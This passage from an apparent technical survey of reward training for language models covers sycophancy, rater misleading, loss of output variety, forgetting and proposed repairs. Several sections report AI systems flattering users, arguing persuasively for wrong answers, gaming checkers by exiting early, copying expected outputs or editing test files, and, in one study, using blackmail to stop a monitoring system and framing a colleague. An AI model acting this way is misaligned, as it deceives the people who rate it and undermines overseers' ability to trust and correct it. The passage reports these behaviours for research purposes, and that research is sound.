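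The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but suppose the main reward favours correction over agreement by 0.5, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards agreement by 0.2. Any one or two changes leave correction ahead, but all three put agreement ahead by 0.1.

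Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias when the person rating a response also wrote the prompt, as happens with thumbs-up ratings. The episode fits their conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its own diagnosis an early assessment.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because some of them had the same bias as the reward. The small group of users who tried the new model before launch seemed to like it. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were positive. The company has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release and will add tests for sycophancy.

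### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

A rater may reward a wrong answer because it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce answers that only look right. In a reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on demonstrations and then on rewards. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because the student raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

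They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The share of correct answers barely changed, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
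| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | Up 18.3 points |

With the specialised reward model, raters who chose between two answers were wrong more than half the time. After reward training, the models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that passed the raters' tests but failed on other inputs.

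A later attempt to reproduce this result, which many researchers had taken as evidence about standard RLHF, found serious faults in the published code. During reward training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually could not have found the answer. The reward model received the question, the options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage, so it could not check the argument against the text. Under these conditions, the model could usually improve its score only by sounding convincing. Re-running the original code produced a model that gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

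When the critics gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, correctness rose along with the reward. They also switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and then cut the passages again. Correctness was much lower than with full passages, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains part of the original result, and the older model or its lack of reasoning probably explains some of the rest.

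In reply, the original researchers said that cutting long texts is common in RLHF software, and that they withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Studying that situation is reasonable, but the paper had presented its setup as normal practice and mentioned neither choice. The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and used no human raters. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they doubted that the truncation could explain most of the effect. The study is still good evidence that reward training teaches persuasion when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

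### A useful reward in the wrong place

A reward that is accurate enough for some kinds of question can be harmful on others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of reward stages. The first stage used a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 comparisons. In early experiments, including mathematics questions in this stage lowered the score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, by 2%. The reward model apparently judged mathematical answers less reliably than a program that compares them with the known solution.

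The team removed mathematics and programming questions from the preference stage and left them to later stages with verifiable rewards. The preference stage still improved the models' performance in both subjects. Wang and colleagues attribute this to less repetition and shorter reasoning, which helped the models finish within the length limit. The harm had come from using the reward to grade mathematics, not from the reward model's general tendency to score concise answers higher.

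Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell after the preference stage. The qualities people like in an answer can conflict with instructions such as writing a fixed number of paragraphs. Wang and colleagues then added a stage that rewarded the model for following such instructions, and the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.2, compared with 70.8 after supervised fine-tuning.

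They also found that small reward models responded more to an answer's style and large ones more to its quality. The reward model with the best score on a standard test did not always produce the best language model.

### Gaming a program's checks

Verifiable rewards go wrong when the program that computes them checks less than the developer wants. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists cases in which test suites accepted programs that passed only the visible tests, and language-model judges accepted meaningless symbols or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer.

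Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to that paper, some think training still works when the checker is wrong up to 20% of the time, and that any cheating comes from the model's earlier training. Others think reward training amplifies cheating, even if the earlier training data contained only a trace of it.

Part of the disagreement may come from different kinds of error. If a checker reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours right answers. But if the checker is reliable except that it accepts any program that exits before the tests run, a model that solves a problem honestly 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average by trying and 1 by exiting early. Training will then make early exits more common, even if few answers use them at first.

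*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a loophole of this predictable kind in puzzles that ask a model to work out a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right result for each example, so a model could pass without finding the rule, for instance by listing the results. To catch this, the researchers also tested each answer on a version of the puzzle with the same logical structure but different labels, where only a general rule would still work. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, took such shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, did not.

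That comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. So the researchers trained models themselves. Training with the lax checker produced shortcuts, and using a checker that included the relabelled puzzles eliminated them.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) directly measured how much true reward a model loses when it trains against a faulty checker. In each run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against one of seven deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. Compared with training on the exact reward, one overly lenient checker lowered the model's true reward in every repeated run, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them. A lenient checker of a different design lowered it even more.

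Cheating on tests can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would usually fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as exiting before the tests ran or copying the expected outputs. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

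The researchers then tested for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that monitored it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct scores rose as the model began to cheat. They did not rise in runs where the model never discovered the cheats, or when the researchers fixed the loopholes. The setup made cheating almost unavoidable, so the results show what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but not how often that happens in normal training.

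### Repairs and their limits

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief:

penalty = β × log(average of exp(r/β) for agreement / average for correction)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.5 at every β, so both kinds of answer earn 0.5 and the model still agrees 40% of the time. When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on β. In the example with some absurd answers, it is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 0.25. This penalty produces the model closest to the one training would have given without it, among all trained models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model.

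The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs during training. Penalising agreement with true beliefs would teach the model to contradict users who are right. If the detector misses subtle agreement, such as a misleading choice of facts, training will favour the answers it misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their exact penalty in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

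A stronger KL penalty needs no detector, but it holds back good changes as much as bad ones. Keeping agreement below 45% in the muscle example would require a β of at least 2.4. At that setting, a clearer style of explanation that also started at 40% and earned 0.5 more would rise only to 45%. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

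Developers can also change the raters. If the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right, having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers would reduce sycophancy. Adding raters helps only if their errors cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may push many raters' judgments in the same direction. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no results yet. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing but false answer 40% of the time and exhausted ones 75% of the time. If each group supplies half of the labels, raters will choose the false answer 57.5% of the time overall, and collecting more labels from the same workforce would only make the estimate of that figure more precise.

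For verifiable rewards, the most direct repair is a better checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checker with large numbers of trick answers before training starts, which can reveal, for example, that the checker accepts printed output as proof that a program works. Such tests find only the loopholes that someone thought to try or that the search happened to reach. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes a correction during training, based on audits of whether the answers are really correct. In simple one-step decision problems, this correction reduced cheating and increased correctness. Audits need a source of truth better than the checker, and the checker is needed only when that source can't be used on every answer.

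Another repair is meant to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, without removing the cheating itself. In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a note to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. The researchers then tried to teach a model the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to cheat it scored worse for misconduct than a model that had never seen the documents. It is also unsettled whether the prompt works, because a replication by Golechha and colleagues, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit.

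### Whether demonstrations escape the problem

Demonstrations carry their writers' biases too, but SFT has no step that amplifies them. Training on a reward learned from the same people's choices can turn a slight preference into a habit of the model, as in the rise from 40% to 83%. Demonstrations also stay fixed during training, so the model cannot search for answers that exploit a mistake in them. A developer can also read them before training begins.

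SFT loses much of this protection when a reward selects the demonstrations. In the muscle example, the highest-scoring of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections, which happens 13% of the time. SFT on the selected answers would therefore train the model towards 87% agreement, slightly more than KL-penalised training with β = 0.25. SFT on answers copied from another developer's reward-trained model has the same problem, because a bias in that model's reward can reach the new model without any further reward training.

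Imitation alone can also produce convincing errors. In Wen and colleagues' passage task, the SFT models had learned from answers and arguments written by others. Even before reward training, these models gave wrong answers that people accepted 41% to 47% of the time. A model that copies persuasive writing without the knowledge behind it will sometimes argue persuasively for something false, much as a model trained on correct answers learns to guess.

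The wider effects of cheating can also come from demonstrations. Jose and Stastny cite work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Others found similar effects from demonstrations of cheating on tests. Someone has to put bad demonstrations in the dataset, where a careful reader might notice them, but a model trained with a faulty reward can produce bad examples itself during training and get high scores for them.

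## What happens to qualities the reward does not mention

A reward can be accurate and still cover only part of what people want. Unit tests check whether a program works but not whether a colleague could read it, and a score for one story cannot show that a hundred stories all end the same way. Researchers have mostly studied two such qualities: how much a model's answers to one prompt vary, and how well the model keeps skills that the new training does not use. Reward training often reduces variety, but it preserves old skills better than SFT.

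### Better answers, less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured the quality and variety of a model's answers after each stage of RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They used the reward model both for RLHF, with β = 0.05, and for best-of-16 selection from the SFT model's summaries. For a second task, following instructions, they used similar models that the AlpacaFarm project had released. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

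To test generalisation, the researchers gave the summarisers news articles and the other models two unfamiliar sets of instructions. RLHF beat SFT on every set. On news articles, all three methods lost about the same amount of quality, so RLHF's lead stayed about the same. On the hardest set, where each instruction had several steps, RLHF lost much less quality than SFT. But the news result depends on the judge. In a check with 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

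The researchers measured variety by having each summariser write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, then scoring each set in three ways. The first score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second is the average distance between vectors that represent the meaning of each summary. The third uses a classifier to find sentences that contradict or imply each other. The RLHF summaries varied far less than the SFT summaries on the first two scores and about as much on the third.

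Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, another open model. The table gives the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Measure | Same post: SFT | Same post: RLHF | Different posts: SFT | Different posts: best-of-N | Different posts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
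| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The RLHF model's 16 summaries of a post were nearly identical, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. LLaMA and the smaller OPT models did lose some variety across posts as well.

The best-of-N results help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF, yet LLaMA's best-of-16 summaries of different posts varied about as much as SFT's. The reward model's preferences therefore do not by themselves explain the loss of variety across posts. The larger loss, among summaries of the same post, is harder to explain because Kirk and colleagues give no best-of-N scores for it. Best-of-16 also stays close to the SFT model, at a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, while reinforcement learning usually moves much further away, so the cause could be the amount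 of optimisation rather than the kind.

When the researchers tried KL penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1, higher values made the summaries less varied and generally worse. In theory, a large β should pull the optimum back towards the more varied SFT model, so training had probably not reached the optimum. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety among the instruction-following models, but they suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, do not work well on longer answers.

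### Where newer models lose variety

Demonstrations can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than rewards do. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

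| Version | SFT | DPO | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT can raise or lower variety, depending on the data. The Think version learned to reason from 2.3 million solutions, all written by two other models, so its data may not have contained much variety. One of those models, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with rewards, so the SFT stage may have passed on some narrowing that a reward had caused. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and trained on answers from more sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost variety.

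RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reward training and kept nearly all its variety. However, its variants solved only 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Think solved 93%. Much of a weak model's variety consists of different mistakes, which are not worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among only the correct answers. By this measure, 83% of the loss of variety remained on instructions with exact constraints, about 60% in mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

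Developers often sample many answers to a question and take the most common one, which helps less when a model has lost variety among its correct answers. Two versions of Olmo 3 each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common answer added 15 percentage points for the version with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other.

Variety is part of what readers want from fiction. Stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons, but they varied 63% less in meaning. Think's wording became much more varied, so a developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have missed this loss. Switching off Think's step-by-step reasoning did not restore variety of meaning on most tasks, though it helped slightly with stories.

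### Adding variety to the reward

Some of the narrowing is already present in the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers under the reward-tilted distribution:

tilted(A) / tilted(B) = (ref(A) / ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the reference model proves a theorem in a common way 60% of the time, in an unusual way 4% of the time, and otherwise fails. If both proofs earn 1 and failures earn 0, the common proof is 15 times as likely as the unusual one both before training and at the optimum, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives them probabilities of 94% and 6%. But if one answer earns slightly more than another, a small β makes it almost certain to be chosen over the other. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by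 about 10⁴³.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a bonus that offsets an answer's rarity. They set a threshold for good answers, find the good answer that the reference model gives most often, and replace the reward of every other good answer y with

new reward = r(most common) + β × log(ref(most common) / ref(y))

In the example, the unusual proof now earns 1.27 instead of 1, and the optimal policy produces each proof about half the time. The correction works like the reward that evened out rock, paper and scissors, but the program computes it from the reference model's probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this correction raised both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules. They also cite earlier methods that reward diversity explicitly or give a bonus for rarely tried answers.

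*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse. Its fix divides each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, much like the 1/p reward that reproduces SFT. Two answers with rewards of 3 and 1 then end up with probabilities of 75% and 25%, whereas ordinary training without a penalty would put all the probability on the better one. However, mediocre answers also keep some probability. Both corrections also depend on an accurate reward, since a wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same bonus for being rare.

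### Reward training forgets less

Old skills, however, seem to survive reward training better than SFT, even when the reward does not measure them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models with equal gains on the new task. Reward training hardly changed the scores on six older tests, which covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. SFT's gains came with substantial losses, especially in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

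*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same with other tasks and models. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss means a slight improvement. The SFT demonstrations came from a larger Llama model.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on other tasks | Reward: gain | Reward: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
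| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Before training, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles it won none, and after reward training it won 42.0%. SFT with smaller updates caused less forgetting but did not reach the same performance on the new task. The models here failed at tasks unrelated to their training, whereas the loss in Chu and colleagues' card game occurred when the rules of the trained task changed.

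Reward training can cause forgetting, as it did when Rufus-Air's science score fell during its coding stage. The two studies of forgetting used models of at most 8 billion parameters and trained each one on a single new task, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a long series of reward stages.

### How far the model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model drifts from its starting point on the new task's prompts, measured by KL(start ‖ trained). They tested this with a small image network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve based on drift, covering both SFT and reward training, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.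 Changes in the network's parameters explained at most 58%.

In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting. One model drifted less under one kind of SFT than under another but forgot more. Drift is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting but doesn't fully explain it.

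The digit task shows why the two methods cause different amounts of drift. Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 the labels 4, 6 and 9 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and both 4 and 6 count as correct. The nearest distribution that is always correct drops the 9 and rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. Its KL divergence from the starting distribution is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the network instead learns from demonstrations that always use the label 6, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20. Reward training strengthens the correct labels that the network already gives, so it tends towards the nearest solution.

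Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of models. Their proof measures drift in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the starting one, which predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%. They also worked out the correct labelling of the whole digit task that was closest to what the model already did, and used it as demonstrations. The model forgot even less after SFT on those labels than after reward training, so demonstrations need not cause forgetting if they are close enough to the model's existing behaviour.

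Unlike SFT, reward training uses wrong answers and fresh samples from the current model. The fresh samples seem to explain why it forgets less. On the chemistry questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers, sampled anew at each step, forgot as little as one trained with GRPO. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons.

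Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written before training. These answers are samples from the correct distribution nearest to the starting model, so a model at the SFT optimum should have drifted very little. But the models drifted far and forgot a lot. Sampling new answers before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. Fresh samples therefore appear to correct training as it proceeds, as well as provide a nearby target.

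### Why narrow answers need not mean lost skills

Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it tolerates omissions. This seems likely to cause forgetting, since a model could omit an old skill. Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation to show when this happens. They represented the old skill and the new task as two bell curves, and trained a model to reach the new curve while they measured its overlap with the old one.

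When the model was a single bell curve, it could reach the new task only by moving away from the old skill. Reverse KL lost more of the old overlap (0.70) than forward KL (0.64), as the name "mode-seeking" suggests. When the model had two curves, one of which already covered the old skill, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL left the old curve largely intact. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task. Forward KL was trained on data only from the new task, and it shifted probability from the old curve to cover that data. A language model is more like the second case, because it can respond to different prompts in different ways. When the new task was further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

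Training can reduce a model's variety without weakening its old skills, or the reverse, because variety is the spread of answers to one prompt, while an old skill is behaviour on other prompts. Suppose a model gives ten correct answers to a question equally often. If reward training settles on one of them, the KL divergence from the old distribution is log 10, or 2.3. If SFT instead teaches a correct answer that the model used to give once in a million attempts, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. Both models now give a single answer, but the second has moved six times as far, so its other skills are at more risk if drift drives forgetting. A large and varied set of demonstrations in an unfamiliar style could leave the model with plenty of variety on the new task but weaker skills elsewhere.

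### Combining a checker with human examples

Staying close to the starting model protects only what that model already did well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to add some of the missing qualities to the reward. They train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the demonstrations from the model's answers, and set

reward = correct × D

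Here correct is 1 if an answer passes a check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. The model trains to raise the average reward minus a KL penalty, while the discriminator keeps learning from the model's latest answers. For any feature of an answer, the best possible discriminator gives

D = demonstrators' share / (demonstrators' share + model's share)

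where the shares are how often the demonstrators and the model produce that feature. If a tenth of human stories are ominous but half of the model's are, an ominous story gets a D of 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17. If only a twentieth of the model's stories are ominous, the same story gets 0.67. The reward for one story thus depends on what the model's other stories are like, so it can steer proportions that a fixed reward for single answers usually cannot.

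The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired faulty programs. Programmers usually change very little, but a model trained only on unit tests learned to rewrite whole programs, although it was prompted not to. SFT produced small edits that were often wrong. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as programmers'.

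The second task was writing stories. A language model, rather than a program, judged whether each story was better than a human one, and a stronger model judged the final results. The combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the first model's judgments alone did slightly better, but over half of the stories had an ominous tone and about 30% were overwritten, a fault that almost never appeared with the other methods.

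In the third task, a model solved arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that tested its answers. With ordinary reward training, it learned to cheat almost every time. The combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and kept cheating at about 1%. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, which cheated in a tenth of them. In theory, a perfect discriminator would accept cheating at roughly that rate, so the method doesn't guarantee a rate as low as 1%, and demonstrations with more cheating could lead to a worse result.

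Damani and colleagues also tested SFT followed by reward training with a KL penalty. On the puzzles, cheating stayed above 96% at every penalty weight they tried, up to β = 0.01. But these penalties were weak. If the SFT model cheats as often as its demonstrations, switching to constant cheating adds a penalty of 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.02, while passing the test gives a reward of 1. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the cheating, but in story writing the strongest one tested already limited the win rate and still left the stories less human-like than the combined reward did.

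The results favour using each signal for what it conveys most directly. With the discriminator alone, the model's repairs were short but no more often correct. It is easy to see that human repairs are short, but much harder to work out from them what makes a repair work. Unit tests check whether a repair works and place no limit on its style. Like any reward learned from demonstrations, the discriminator contains no information beyond what is in the demonstrations, but it can apply that information to answers the demonstrators never wrote.

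Adding the signals worked about as well as multiplying them for program repair, but much worse on the puzzles, where a cheating answer still earned its point for passing the test. Multiplication removes that point once the discriminator detects the cheating, but it can still reward a less reliable method more. A method that always works but has a D of 0.2 earns 0.2 on average, while a more human-like one that works half the time and has a D of 0.5 earns 0.25.

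The developer also has to choose the discriminator's input. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Giving it brief descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the judge's scores. A quality that those descriptions omit, such as sentence rhythm, has no direct effect on the discriminator's part of the reward.
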